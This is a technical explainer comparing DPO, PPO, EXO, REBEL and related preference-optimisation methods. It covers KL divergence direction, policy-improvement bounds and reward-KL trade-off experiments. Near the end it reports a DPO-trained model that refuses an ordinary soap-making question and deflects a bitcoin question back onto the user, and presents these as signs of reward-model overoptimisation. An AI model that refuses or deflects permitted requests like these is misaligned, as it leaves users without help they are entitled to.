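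With a smaller β, the same gap in probabilities corresponds to a smaller gap in rewards, so both coins move closer to fair. When β = 0.5, their biases are 0.731 and 0.604 instead of 0.881 and 0.7. The uniform reference also matters because the implied preference depends on π/π_ref, and it equals the policy's own probability only if the reference assigns both responses the same probability.

With three or more responses, the forward KL divergence also weights each response by its probability under the target, while the DPO loss weights each pair by its frequency in the data. In general, no choice of β makes the two equal.

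### When DPO becomes a forward KL divergence

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless prove in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that a generalised form of DPO minimises a forward KL divergence. Their version draws K responses per prompt, instead of two, from the reference policy. A softmax over the rewards gives each response a target share, and a softmax over the implicit rewards gives the policy's share. The loss is the cross-entropy between these shares, which reduces to the soft-label DPO loss when K = 2.

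As K goes to infinity, the sampled responses represent the whole distribution, and the gradient of the loss becomes that of a forward KL divergence. The theorem requires soft labels, samples from the reference policy and the limit of large K, so it doesn't show that ordinary DPO on pairs minimises KL(π* || π).

There is a further qualification, which concerns β. With DPO's usual settings, the divergence in the theorem compares tempered versions of the two policies:

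$$\hat\pi\propto\pi^{\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta},\qquad \hat\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$$

The tempered policy lies between the reference and the current policy. With β = 0.1, it keeps a tenth of each log-ratio. Tempering explains the table above. For β = 0.5, the tempered policy is (0.604, 0.396), the target is (0.731, 0.269), and the forward KL divergence between them is 0.035. Ji and colleagues simplify their discussion by moving β from the policy to the reward. This gives the plain KL(π* || π), but the loss differs from standard DPO unless β = 1.

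Their own method, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), swaps the two distributions inside the loss, so on a pair it minimises kl(q || p) instead of kl(p || q). They prove that, with β on the reward, the gradient of the EXO loss becomes −1/β times the gradient of J as K goes to infinity. In that limit, EXO moves the policy in the same direction as an exact policy gradient, although all its samples come from the reference policy.

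One can see how this works by differentiating EXO's loss on a pair, which gives a pair weight of

$$\beta\,q(1-q)\,(\Delta_r-\Delta_\pi)$$

The last factor is the weight from the policy gradient, up to a constant. The factor q(1 − q) corrects for the fixed samples. A policy that nearly always gives the same response would rarely generate two different responses, and q(1 − q) shrinks the weight accordingly. In the two-response case with β = 1 and a uniform reference, the correction is exact. EXO's expected step is then half the gradient of J for every policy, because half of the sampled pairs contain the same response twice and contribute nothing. With more responses and K = 2, the correction is approximate.

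EXO also needs a value for p when the data contain only human choices. Ji and colleagues set it to 1 − ε for the recorded winner, for a small constant ε. With ε = 0.001, this amounts to giving every labelled pair a reward margin of 6.9, however close the two responses were.

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) places DPO and EXO in a larger family of methods based on f-divergences. An f-divergence between distributions P and Q is the average under Q of f(P/Q), where f is convex and f(1) = 0. With P as the policy's shares and Q as the target's, f(u) = −log u gives DPO and f(u) = u log u gives EXO. For DPO on human choices, the paper uses the same smoothed labels and lets ε go to zero.

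They prove that every member of the family has the target policy as its optimum, assuming unlimited model capacity and perfect optimisation. Their proof that the loss equals an f-divergence between the full (tempered) distributions again requires K to go to infinity. The divergence names can mislead, because Han and colleagues write the policy first in every divergence and so call DPO's divergence "reverse KL", while Ji and colleagues call the same quantity "forward KL".

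### When the model cannot represent the target

If a model can represent the target policy exactly, an ideal optimiser will reach it whichever direction of the divergence it minimises. Real models may not be able to, and Ji and colleagues cite a proof that models which generate text token by token can't represent every distribution of the target's form. When a model can't represent the target, the two directions favour different approximations.

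For example, a deliberately limited model might write two words and choose British or American spelling for each independently, with the same probability both times. The reference policy uses each spelling half the time, so half of its responses mix the two. Consistent responses have a reward of 0.4 and mixed ones have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the target policy gives all-British responses a probability of 49%, all-American ones 49% and mixed ones 2%. The model can't reach this target because it can't coordinate its two choices.

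The forward KL divergence is lowest at the starting point, where the model uses each spelling half the time. Favouring British spelling would reduce the number of mixed responses, but it would also make all-American responses rare, which forward KL penalises heavily. Researchers call this mass-covering or mean-seeking behaviour. Here it leaves half the model's responses mixed, although the target almost never mixes spellings.

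The reverse KL divergence is lowest when the model uses one spelling about 98% of the time. About 96% of the responses then use that spelling consistently, and 4% mix the two. The reverse KL divergence falls from 1.33 to 0.67 nats, while the forward KL divergence rises from 0.60 to 3.09 nats. This behaviour is called mode-seeking because the policy concentrates on one group of good responses and almost never produces the other. The policy gets more reward, but its responses are less varied.

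In this example, DPO with soft labels stays at the starting point if the pairs are drawn once from the reference policy. Pairs that favour all-British responses balance pairs that favour all-American ones, and the loss is convex in the log-odds of choosing British spelling, so no other value of the log-odds gives a lower loss. If fresh pairs are drawn from the current policy during training, sampling noise eventually gives one spelling a small lead. Consistent responses in that spelling then appear in more pairs, and the policy moves to choosing it about 98% of the time, as it would under the policy gradient.

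The forward-KL description therefore fits offline DPO better than online DPO, and it was for online DPO that Wu and colleagues reported weaker KL control. Even with online sampling, DPO's logistic weight can change the outcome. If β = 1 and the rewards are 4 and 0, the target stays the same, but the DPO weight hardly grows at such large margins. Online DPO then returns to the starting point after a small disturbance, while the policy gradient still moves away from it.

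### Does the direction matter in practice?

Ji and colleagues tested their account by having GPT-2 Large, a small language model, continue film reviews with positive sentiment. DPO with K = 4 improved on DPO trained on preference pairs, but its trade-off between reward and KL divergence worsened at K = 8. They attribute the decline to mean-seeking behaviour. This fits the theory, since a larger K brings the loss closer to the forward KL divergence, but the theorem covers only the limit of large K and doesn't predict a decline between K = 4 and K = 8.

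Among 256 sampled continuations of a prompt, the policy trained with DPO gave too much probability to those that the reference policy rarely produces, while the policy trained with EXO closely matched the target on the common ones.

Their comparisons on larger tasks are less tidy. With a learned reward model and GPT-4 as judge, these are the win rates against the starting model:

| Task | DPO | PPO | EXO |
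|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 70.0% | 77.0% | 88.5% |
| Dialogue | 75.5% | 66.5% | 83.5% |

PPO and EXO both aim to minimize the reverse KL divergence, yet PPO did worse than DPO on dialogue, so the direction of the divergence can't be the only factor. PPO's noisy updates may explain part of the gap.

Han and colleagues varied the direction gradually, using a family of divergences with a parameter α that runs from EXO's divergence at 0 to DPO's at 1. On the dialogue task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model did best at α = 0.1, close to EXO's divergence, with a win rate of 80.5% against the starting model. Ji and colleagues had reported win rates of 73.0% for EXO and 58.0% for DPO when training on preference pairs.

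On general chat benchmarks, however, Han and colleagues chose values close to DPO's end of the range for Llama 3 and Mistral models, with 0.99 in three of four settings and 0.925 in the other. Those runs replaced the log-ratio to the reference policy with a length-normalised log-probability, so their loss no longer measured a distance to π*. The results still give little reason to expect that one direction is best everywhere.

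### The same destination by different routes

DPO and the policy gradient have the same optimum, the target policy π*, if the preference pairs link all responses, the labels reflect the true preference probabilities and the model can represent π*. DPO's excess loss and the reverse KL divergence are then each zero only when π = π*.

Near the target policy π*, DPO and policy-gradient updates also follow similar paths. The forward and reverse KL divergences there are both approximately half the variance of log(π/π*). If the reward margins are also small, DPO's average coin-flip divergence over fresh pairs is about β²/2 times the reverse KL divergence. This agrees with the factor of β/2 between the DPO step and the gradient of J, since the gradient of J already contains one factor of β.

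Farther from the target, which of two policies is closer can depend on the distance used, so a step that reduces DPO's distance need not raise J. When one of the three conditions fails, the final policy can differ too. Gaps in the preference pairs leave some probabilities undetermined, and if the labels always favour the higher-reward response, DPO's loss has no finite optimum. A model too limited to represent the target may converge to a different approximation of it, as in the spelling example.

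## Does a DPO step guarantee an improvement, and does a PPO step?

A small enough step along the exact policy gradient never lowers J, but a DPO step can, even with exact gradients and fresh samples. PPO keeps only part of the policy gradient's guarantee because it works from estimates and takes steps of finite size, which it limits only loosely. Neither method is guaranteed to stay on the reward-KL frontier.

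### Three separate guarantees

Wu and colleagues contrast strict policy improvement in PPO and P3O with the lack of a guarantee about DPO's trade-off. These are different properties. A training step could carry any of three guarantees:

- J is no lower than before.
- Expected reward is no lower than before.
- The policy is still on the reward-KL frontier.

In the toy example with a good and a bad response, expected reward and J can move in opposite directions. With β = 1, the target policy gives the good response 23% of the time. If training continues to 30%, expected reward rises, but J falls from 0.159 to 0.146 because KL divergence increases by more than expected reward does. Moving back to 23% raises J and lowers expected reward. Both policies are on the frontier because, with only two responses, every policy that favours the good one more than the reference policy does is on it.

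With three or more responses, a policy can also raise both J and expected reward at every step while moving off the frontier, if some of its changes increase KL divergence but add little reward. So even if Wu and colleagues are right about both methods, they haven't shown that the methods differ. They would need to show that PPO stays closer to the frontier than DPO does, or that DPO fails to improve J.

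### The improvement bounds behind PPO

The gradient of J points in the direction in which J rises fastest, so a small enough step along it raises J unless the gradient is zero. This leaves open how small the step has to be. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave an explicit answer for one kind of update. They mix the current policy π with an alternative π′, so that the new policy follows π′ with probability α at each decision:

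$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi+\alpha\,\pi'$$

For a language model, a decision is the choice of the next token, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Writing η for expected reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, their theorem is

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})-\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

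Here 𝔸 is the average advantage of the choices π′ makes, over the states that the current policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of that advantage in any single state. The first term is the gain we would expect if the visited states stayed the same. The second is a penalty because π′ chooses different tokens and so reaches different contexts, where it may do badly.

The guaranteed gains are small. If the largest possible reward is R, Kakade and Langford show that setting α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and an average advantage of 0.1, the new policy follows π′ in one in 4,000 decisions, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

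Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound from mixtures to any pair of policies. Their method, TRPO, is the direct ancestor of PPO. They measure the change in policy by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and take the largest value D over all states:

$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2$$

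L is a surrogate for the new policy's expected reward. It uses the new policy's action probabilities but the states the old policy visits, so one can estimate it from samples already collected. In this version, ε is the largest absolute advantage of any single action. Since D² is at most the largest KL divergence in any state, the bound also holds with that divergence in place of D².

The right-hand side equals the old policy's expected reward when the policy doesn't change. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side therefore has a higher expected reward. An algorithm that repeatedly maximises this lower bound never lowers the expected reward.

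This proof assumes exact knowledge of the advantage of every action in every state, and control over the divergence in every state. It also gives impractically small steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the coefficient on the KL divergence is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.0001 nats incurs a penalty of almost 4 units of reward. In practice, the TRPO algorithm drops the penalty and maximises L subject to a fixed limit on the average KL divergence, which it estimates from samples. The region within that limit is the trust region. Schulman, Levine and colleagues report that TRPO still "tends to give monotonic improvement". *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that the reward a step of this kind can lose is bounded by an amount that depends on the size of the trust region, but this doesn't guarantee that the step increases reward.

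These bounds concern expected reward under a fixed reward function. The penalised reward used for language models changes with the policy, so J needs one more term. Let r̃_old be the reward minus the KL penalty, with the penalty computed from the previous policy and then held fixed. Substituting the definitions gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r_{\text{old}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[\tilde r_{\text{old}}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

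An update that improves the frozen reward improves J only if the improvement exceeds β times the KL divergence from the previous policy. A small enough step meets this condition because the divergence shrinks with the square of the step size, while the improvement shrinks only linearly.

### What PPO loses by clipping

Instead of limiting divergence as TRPO does, PPO clips each token's probability ratio, ρ = π/π_old. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the total variation distance at a given state is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks |ρ − 1| only for the sampled token, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

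The probability ratio can overstate or understate how much the policy has changed. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping blocks any further increase, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. If a dominant token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping doesn't limit this update even though 19% of the total probability has moved.

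Clipping also doesn't pull a policy back. Once a token's ratio is outside the range, its gradient is zero, but updates from other tokens change the same parameters and can push the ratio further out. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, conclude that clipped updates don't guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) calls clipping a heuristic and reviews attempts to repair it, including a smooth penalty with its optimum exactly at PPO's clipping boundary. Outside that boundary, the penalty's gradient pulls the ratio back.

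A PPO step can also fail because it uses estimated advantages, whereas TRPO's theorem needs exact ones. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that errors in an approximate value function can corrupt policy updates even with unlimited data, and that no version of Kakade and Langford's method with function approximation keeps its step-by-step guarantee. Samples can also miss the reward entirely. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states in which a policy acting at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the rewarded state, and until then any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. A language model that almost never writes a good response to some prompt has a similar problem.

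### Why long responses make the bound useless

In language-model training there is usually no discounting, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) is then infinite. Qi and colleagues derive a version of the bound for responses of T tokens, in which the penalty is

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

where ξ is the largest absolute reward. The penalty grows with the square of the length because a change at one token alters the context of every later token.

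In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate the classical bound for rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token between the old and new policies. For a response of 4,096 tokens, the bound on the error is 1,677, although the expected reward can't change by more than 1. At 100 tokens, the same formula gives 0.99.

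They then prove several tighter bounds, some of which grow only as T or T^{3/2}. In their worked example, the best combination reduces the error from 1,677 to between 4.1 and 8.2, depending on what is known about the two policies. Even an error of 4.1 is four times the whole range of the reward, so to guarantee an improvement, the surrogate would have to predict a gain larger than any policy can achieve. The bounds become informative only for much smaller divergences.

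Most of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, and Li and colleagues show that controlling the average doesn't control the largest. Suppose one context has a divergence of 1 nat and all others have none. As that context becomes rarer, the average tends to zero while the largest value stays at 1. Li and colleagues propose leaving a whole response out of the update if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a limit. Qi and colleagues also prove a bound whose penalty is 4ξ times the total variation distance summed over each response and averaged over responses. This penalty shrinks only in proportion to the step size, while the penalty based on the largest divergence shrinks with the square of the step size.

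The penalty is zero when T = 1, as in methods such as P3O that treat a whole response as a single action. Expected reward is a weighted sum of response probabilities, so reweighting old samples by the ratio of whole-response probabilities makes the surrogate exact on average. But the ratio can be very large. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely, and a few samples dominate the estimate.

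A policy can still improve when the bound doesn't guarantee it. Qi and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 1,460 maths problems. The model could already solve each problem some of the time, so a stable method should end near 100% accuracy. Policy-gradient training without a trust region collapsed, even with the very low learning rates common in this work. Training that directly limited the divergence reached nearly perfect scores.

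They traced the collapse to at most 0.5% of the updates, which lowered the probability of a token in a badly scored response by more than 0.5. Blocking only those updates kept training stable. In a larger experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, GRPO with clipping also became unstable. So policy-gradient training can make a model worse, and in these runs the cause was the kind of large step that the theory excludes.

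### When a DPO step improves J

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, state that no theoretical guarantee links a fall in DPO's loss to a rise in expected reward. They contrast DPO with PPO and GRPO, which optimise the reward directly, though from noisy estimates. They also treat GRPO's own guarantee as unsettled, because PPO's justification for reusing old samples relies on a separate advantage for each token, whereas GRPO gives the whole response one advantage. They therefore ran GRPO only on fresh samples.

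We can say more about DPO in two cases. In the first, the samples are fresh and the margins are small, so DPO's gradient is nearly equivalent to the policy gradient. A small DPO step then raises J unless the gradient is so small that the approximation error outweighs it. With an implicit margin of zero, the soft-label DPO weight is 8% below the value needed for exact proportionality at a reward margin of 1, and 52% below it at a reward margin of 4.

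The other case is a reward that takes only two values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. At the start of training, every pair with one response of each value has the same margin and gets the same weight, and all other pairs get zero weight. The first expected DPO step is then an exact positive multiple of the gradient of J, for any model. Later steps lose this property as the implicit margins of different pairs become unequal.

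### A DPO step that lowers J

The guarantee fails when the margins are larger and unequal. The following counterexample was calculated from the formulas for the two pair weights and doesn't come from the literature. A prompt has three possible responses, each with its own logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability. Training is at its first step, so the policy equals the reference policy. The last two columns show which way each method moves the logits, using exact averages over all pairs and soft labels.

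| Response | Probability | Reward | Policy gradient | DPO, divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 100 | +0.992 | +0.0099 |
| B | 0.89 | 0 | −0.712 | +0.0589 |
| C | 0.10 | −2 | −0.280 | −0.0688 |

Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding the results gives −0.0128, so J falls along the DPO step at a rate of about 0.013β per unit of step. Expected reward falls at the same rate, because the gradient of the KL penalty is zero at the reference policy.

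Each pair in this example pushes the policy in the right direction, but the combined update lowers expected reward. Pairs of B and C make up 17.8% of all pairs, and pairs that include A make up only 2%. The policy gradient compensates for A's rarity by weighting pairs with A about 50 times as heavily as pairs of B and C. DPO weights them only 1.3 times as heavily, so the common pairs dominate and B's logit rises most. Because probabilities sum to one, raising B's logit takes probability from both A and C. Taking it from A lowers expected reward by 0.036β, while taking it from C raises expected reward by only 0.023β.

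The reward gap here is extreme. With these probabilities, J falls only if A's reward exceeds about 64. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 64 over B would mean people prefer A to B by odds of about 6 × 10²⁷ to one. The example refutes a universal guarantee but isn't evidence that DPO often lowers J in practice.

However, ordinary margins are enough when one parameter affects several responses at once, as in a neural network. Suppose a model can give a safe answer with reward 0 or attempt an ambitious one. A quarter of the ambitious answers have reward 4 and the rest have reward −1, so their average reward is 0.25. The model initially gives safe answers 60% of the time, and its single parameter controls only that share.

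The policy gradient favours ambitious answers because their average reward is 0.25, compared with 0 for safe ones. DPO favours the safe answer because it wins 55% of comparisons with ambitious ones. The safe answer usually wins narrowly and sometimes loses badly, but the logistic weight is largely insensitive to how badly it loses. The first DPO step lowers both J and expected reward. With β = 0.1, J is highest when 11% of answers are safe, but DPO settles at 93%, and expected reward falls from 0.10 to 0.02. This is also a constructed case, and a model with more parameters could learn to tell the excellent attempts from the poor ones. When the model can't tell them apart, DPO optimizes something closer to the win rate than to the average reward.

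So a small step along the exact policy gradient can't lower J, but a DPO step can. This difference is in the direction that Wu and colleagues suggest, but their complaint about DPO concerned the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

### Which updates stay on the frontier?

Like the target policy, policies on the frontier have probabilities proportional to π_ref e^{cr} for some c ≥ 0. To stay on the frontier, an update has to change the log-probabilities of all responses to a prompt in proportion to their rewards, apart from a shared constant.

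The natural policy gradient does this. It rescales the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters affects the policy's output probabilities. Steps are then small in terms of KL divergence instead of distance between parameters. When each response has its own logit, a natural gradient step of size η on J adds η times the penalised reward to each response's log-probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Starting from the reference policy, the policy after k steps is

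$$\pi_k\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{c_k r},\qquad c_0=0,\qquad c_{k+1}=c_k+\eta\,(1-\beta c_k)$$

Every policy in this sequence is on the frontier. If ηβ is at most 1, c rises steadily towards 1/β, where the policy equals π*. With β = 0.1 and η = 1, c goes through 1, 1.9 and 2.71 as it approaches 10. Expected reward never falls, because its derivative with respect to c is the variance of the reward. J never falls either. All three guarantees hold, even with finite steps.

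The ordinary policy gradient doesn't stay on the frontier. It moves each logit by the response's advantage multiplied by its probability, so common responses move more than their rewards justify. Suppose three responses have probabilities 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 and rewards 4, 0 and −1. The gradient lowers the logit of the middle response by 0.24 and that of the worst response by only 0.13. The worst response becomes more likely relative to the middle one, which never happens along the frontier.

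Comparing the gain in reward with the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence measures the waste. For a very small step from the reference policy, the KL divergence is half the variance of the changes in log-probability, so the gain as a share of the largest possible gain equals the correlation between the rewards and the changes in log-probability. The table gives this share for the first step in two examples, again calculated directly.

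| Probabilities | Rewards | Natural gradient | Ordinary policy gradient | DPO, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 4, 0, −1 | 100% | 91% | 98% |
| 0.01, 0.89, 0.10 | 100, 0, −2 | 100% | 75% | −3% |

With ordinary margins, the DPO step is closer to the frontier than the policy-gradient step, but in the extreme example it is far worse, so neither method dominates the other. The policy gradient is guaranteed to raise J, but not to do so efficiently. Clipping and a learned value function don't restore the proportionality to reward, so PPO has no guarantee of staying on the frontier either. Wu and colleagues are right that DPO's intermediate steps may not maximise the trade-off, but the same is true of PPO and P3O.

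Natural gradients also help DPO. With the same rescaling, the first DPO step changes each response's log-probability in proportion to its win rate against the policy's other responses. A higher reward always means a higher win rate, so expected reward rises, and the example with rewards of 100, 0 and −2 is no longer a counterexample. The policy still generally leaves the frontier, because win rate isn't proportional to reward.

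These results require a separate parameter for each response. In a real network, even a natural gradient step can only approximate the required changes. According to Gao and colleagues, the natural gradient method also doesn't scale to modern generative models, because it has to invert the Fisher matrix.

### What regression methods guarantee at each step

REBEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, aims for the same update without that matrix. It works in rounds. In each round, the current policy π_t generates pairs of responses, or one response of each pair comes from a fixed dataset. The algorithm then fits a new policy so that the change in its log-ratios predicts the reward margin, by minimising the average of

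$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right]-\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\right)^2$$

This is the same squared loss on margins as in the comparison of pair weights, except that the policy at the start of the current round replaces the fixed reference policy, and 1/η replaces β.

If the fit is perfect for every pair, the new policy is proportional to π_t e^{ηr}. Gao and colleagues note that this is mirror descent, a classical algorithm. With this update, expected reward never falls from one round to the next, the KL divergence between successive policies stays bounded if the rewards are bounded, and the shortfall from the best expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. They also show that solving the regression approximately, with one step of Gauss-Newton (a standard least-squares method), gives the natural policy gradient.

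If the first policy is the reference policy, the policy after k perfect rounds is proportional to π_ref e^{kηr}, so REBEL also moves along the frontier. But it has no fixed target. Without a KL penalty in the reward, c grows by η each round, so one has to stop training at the desired divergence.

The same argument applies to a version of DPO, although Gao and colleagues don't apply it to DPO themselves. In this version, each round resets the reference policy to the current policy, draws fresh pairs and trains on soft labels until the loss reaches its minimum. If the pairs link all responses and the model can represent the result, the minimiser is proportional to π_t e^{r/β}, which is the REBEL update with η = 1/β. Each full round then raises expected reward and keeps the policy on the frontier, although a single gradient step within a round may do neither. Lanchantin and colleagues updated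 the reference policy during training in some of their online DPO runs but didn't train to the minimum between updates.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect fit is a strong assumption. For imperfect fits, they prove the weaker result that if the regression error is small in every round, the resulting policy competes with any policy whose responses the collected data cover well. This limits the final shortfall in reward but doesn't guarantee that every round improves the policy.

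### Convergence guarantees for online DPO

Theorems about DPO itself also tend to concern the final policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies online DPO in rounds and measures success by how far J falls short of its maximum. Each round fits the policy to all preference pairs so far and then adds a new pair.

Their first result is negative. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem with only two responses in which online DPO is likely to fail for a very long time. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, J remains at least 1/8 below its maximum in every round up to

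$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

For β = 0.05 this is 6 rounds, but for β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. The reference policy in the construction almost never gives the better response, so online DPO doesn't sample it and has no comparison to learn from. Policy gradients have the same problem in Kakade and Langford's chain of 50 states, and Xie and colleagues note that PPO has it too. The failure comes from sampling, so changing DPO's pair weight would not fix it.

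Their remedy, XPO, draws one response of each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. It adds to the DPO loss a single term that lowers the probability of the responses drawn from the reference policy, which encourages the model to try other responses. They prove that XPO reaches a nearly optimal J from a reasonable number of comparisons, even if the reference policy rarely produces good responses. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the problem allows efficient exploration. It also assumes that each round minimises the loss exactly, whereas a practical run takes a limited number of gradient steps. A run could meet this guarantee even if J fell in some rounds or the KL divergence rose higher than necessary during training.

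## Do experiments show DPO reaching higher reward with weaker KL control?

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, online DPO reached a higher reward than PPO but also a higher KL divergence from the reference policy. Further training tends to raise both, so this result alone doesn't show that DPO has a worse trade-off. At equal divergence, DPO got a lower reward than P3O in their runs. The evidence that it also did worse than PPO is weaker, and in an earlier experiment offline DPO got a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

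### Online DPO, PPO and P3O on two tasks

The first task was TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, with a starting model of 6 billion parameters. The second was Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of conversations with a chatbot, with starting models of 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. On both tasks, a 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses during training and also supplied the rewards in the plots. The curves therefore show how well each method optimised this proxy for human judgement, and don't directly measure the quality of the responses.

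Every 500 gradient steps, Wu and colleagues averaged the reward and the KL divergence over 200 test prompts for TL;DR and 280 for HH. On TL;DR, DPO converged faster than P3O but had a 25% higher KL divergence at the same reward. At equal divergence, DPO gets 80% of P3O's gain in reward if the gain grows in proportion to KL divergence, or 89% if it grows with the square root of KL divergence.

On HH, P3O had a better reward-KL curve than PPO and DPO at both model sizes, with a reward 0.1 to 0.3 higher. But the plots don't show DPO and PPO together. They compare PPO with the version of P3O that clips each response separately, and DPO with the version that clips them jointly. These two versions have different trade-offs, so we can't rank DPO and PPO by their distance from P3O.

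So TL;DR is the only task where all three curves appear on the same plot. Wu and colleagues concluded from their curves that online DPO is less KL-efficient than PPO, but they quantified only the gap between DPO and P3O.

### What the best HH checkpoints show

For HH, they also report statistics for each method's highest-reward checkpoint. The last column, calculated from the others, is the gain over the starting model divided by the KL divergence.

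| Model | Reward | KL divergence (nats) | Tokens per response | Gain per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.298 | 12.01 | 89 | 0.075 |
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.83 | 80 | 0.091 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.02 | 109 | 0.083 |
| Starting model | −1.195 | 0 | 113 | – |

DPO and P3O earned almost equal rewards, so their KL divergences are easy to compare. DPO's reward was only 0.004 higher, but its KL divergence was 22% higher, close to the 25% on TL;DR. Part of the difference comes from length, because KL divergence adds up over tokens and DPO's responses were 10% longer. DPO's KL divergence per token was about 11% higher.

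DPO and PPO are much harder to compare because DPO moved 5 nats farther from the starting model. DPO gained 0.90 over that model and PPO gained 0.58. PPO gained more per nat, but on a concave frontier the average gain per nat always falls with distance, so two checkpoints of a single training run could show the same pattern.

Ranking the two methods requires guessing what reward PPO would have reached at 12.01 nats. If its gain had kept growing in proportion to KL divergence, it would have reached 1.00, more than DPO's 0.90. If the gain had grown with the square root of KL divergence, it would have reached only 0.76, and DPO would have the better trade-off. The square root is a reasonable assumption because the frontier has exactly this shape when rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed. The same check puts P3O ahead of DPO under either assumption.

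Wu and colleagues report that a straight line fitted their TL;DR curves well. This doesn't show that the whole curve is a line through the starting point, as the first assumption has it, because a square-root curve is also nearly straight over a short stretch away from the origin. The ideal frontier can't be such a line, because its slope at any point equals the corresponding β, which becomes very large near the reference policy.

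The checkpoints can also be compared by the regularised objective J, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence in nats. DPO's checkpoint has a higher J than PPO's only if β is below 0.063. When Wu and colleagues varied P3O's KL coefficient, they tried values on both sides of this threshold, from 0.02 to 0.2. P3O's checkpoint has a higher J than DPO's for any β above 0.002.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward also affects the comparison. Because this choice ignores KL divergence, it tends to pick checkpoints where KL divergence is high. If the three methods share the same β and converge fully, they all reach the same target policy, with the same reward and KL divergence. The differences in the table therefore reflect how far each run had progressed, or how imperfectly it had converged, as well as its efficiency.

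### Did the higher reward mean better responses?

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose the more helpful of two HH responses from the same checkpoints. DPO won 49.5% of its comparisons with P3O according to the reward model and 45.4% according to GPT-4. GPT-4 chose P3O in 57.0% of its comparisons with PPO and 69.3% of those with the starting model.

The reward model predicted the last two results well. Putting the differences in average reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives win rates of about 58% and 71% for P3O. For DPO against P3O it gives 50%, but GPT-4 preferred DPO's responses nearly 5 percentage points less often than that. DPO also had the largest KL divergence. Wu and colleagues conclude that matching GPT-4's judgements requires adjusting the reward win rate for KL divergence.

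This would make sense if DPO had drifted to responses that the reward model overrates. In the examples Wu and colleagues print, the DPO model answers a request for help understanding bitcoin by asking the user to describe what bitcoin is. Asked how to make soap at home, it advises against trying. The P3O model does answer the soap question, but suggests freezing the ingredients and using deodorants. Wu and colleagues chose these examples to show P3O at its best, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it was.

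The evidence for a real drop in quality is weak. Each point on the HH curves comes from 280 prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a result of 45.4% would be only about 1.5 standard errors below an even split.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter just as much. Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people on TL;DR, comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's. People preferred DPO's in 58% of cases. GPT-4 favored PPO's when asked only which summary covered the important points better, choosing DPO's in 47% of cases, but favored DPO's in 54% when also asked which was more concise. GPT-4 agreed with individual people only about two-thirds of the time, which was about as often as people agreed with each other.

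They also noticed that GPT-4 favoured longer summaries more than people did. The same bias on HH would have helped DPO, whose responses were longer than P3O's. Length bias is therefore unlikely to explain DPO's lower score.

PPO had a lower reward than P3O, and its responses were also worse in GPT-4's evaluation. A model can keep its KL divergence small by hardly changing, so a small divergence isn't a benefit in itself.

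### Offline DPO against PPO on film reviews

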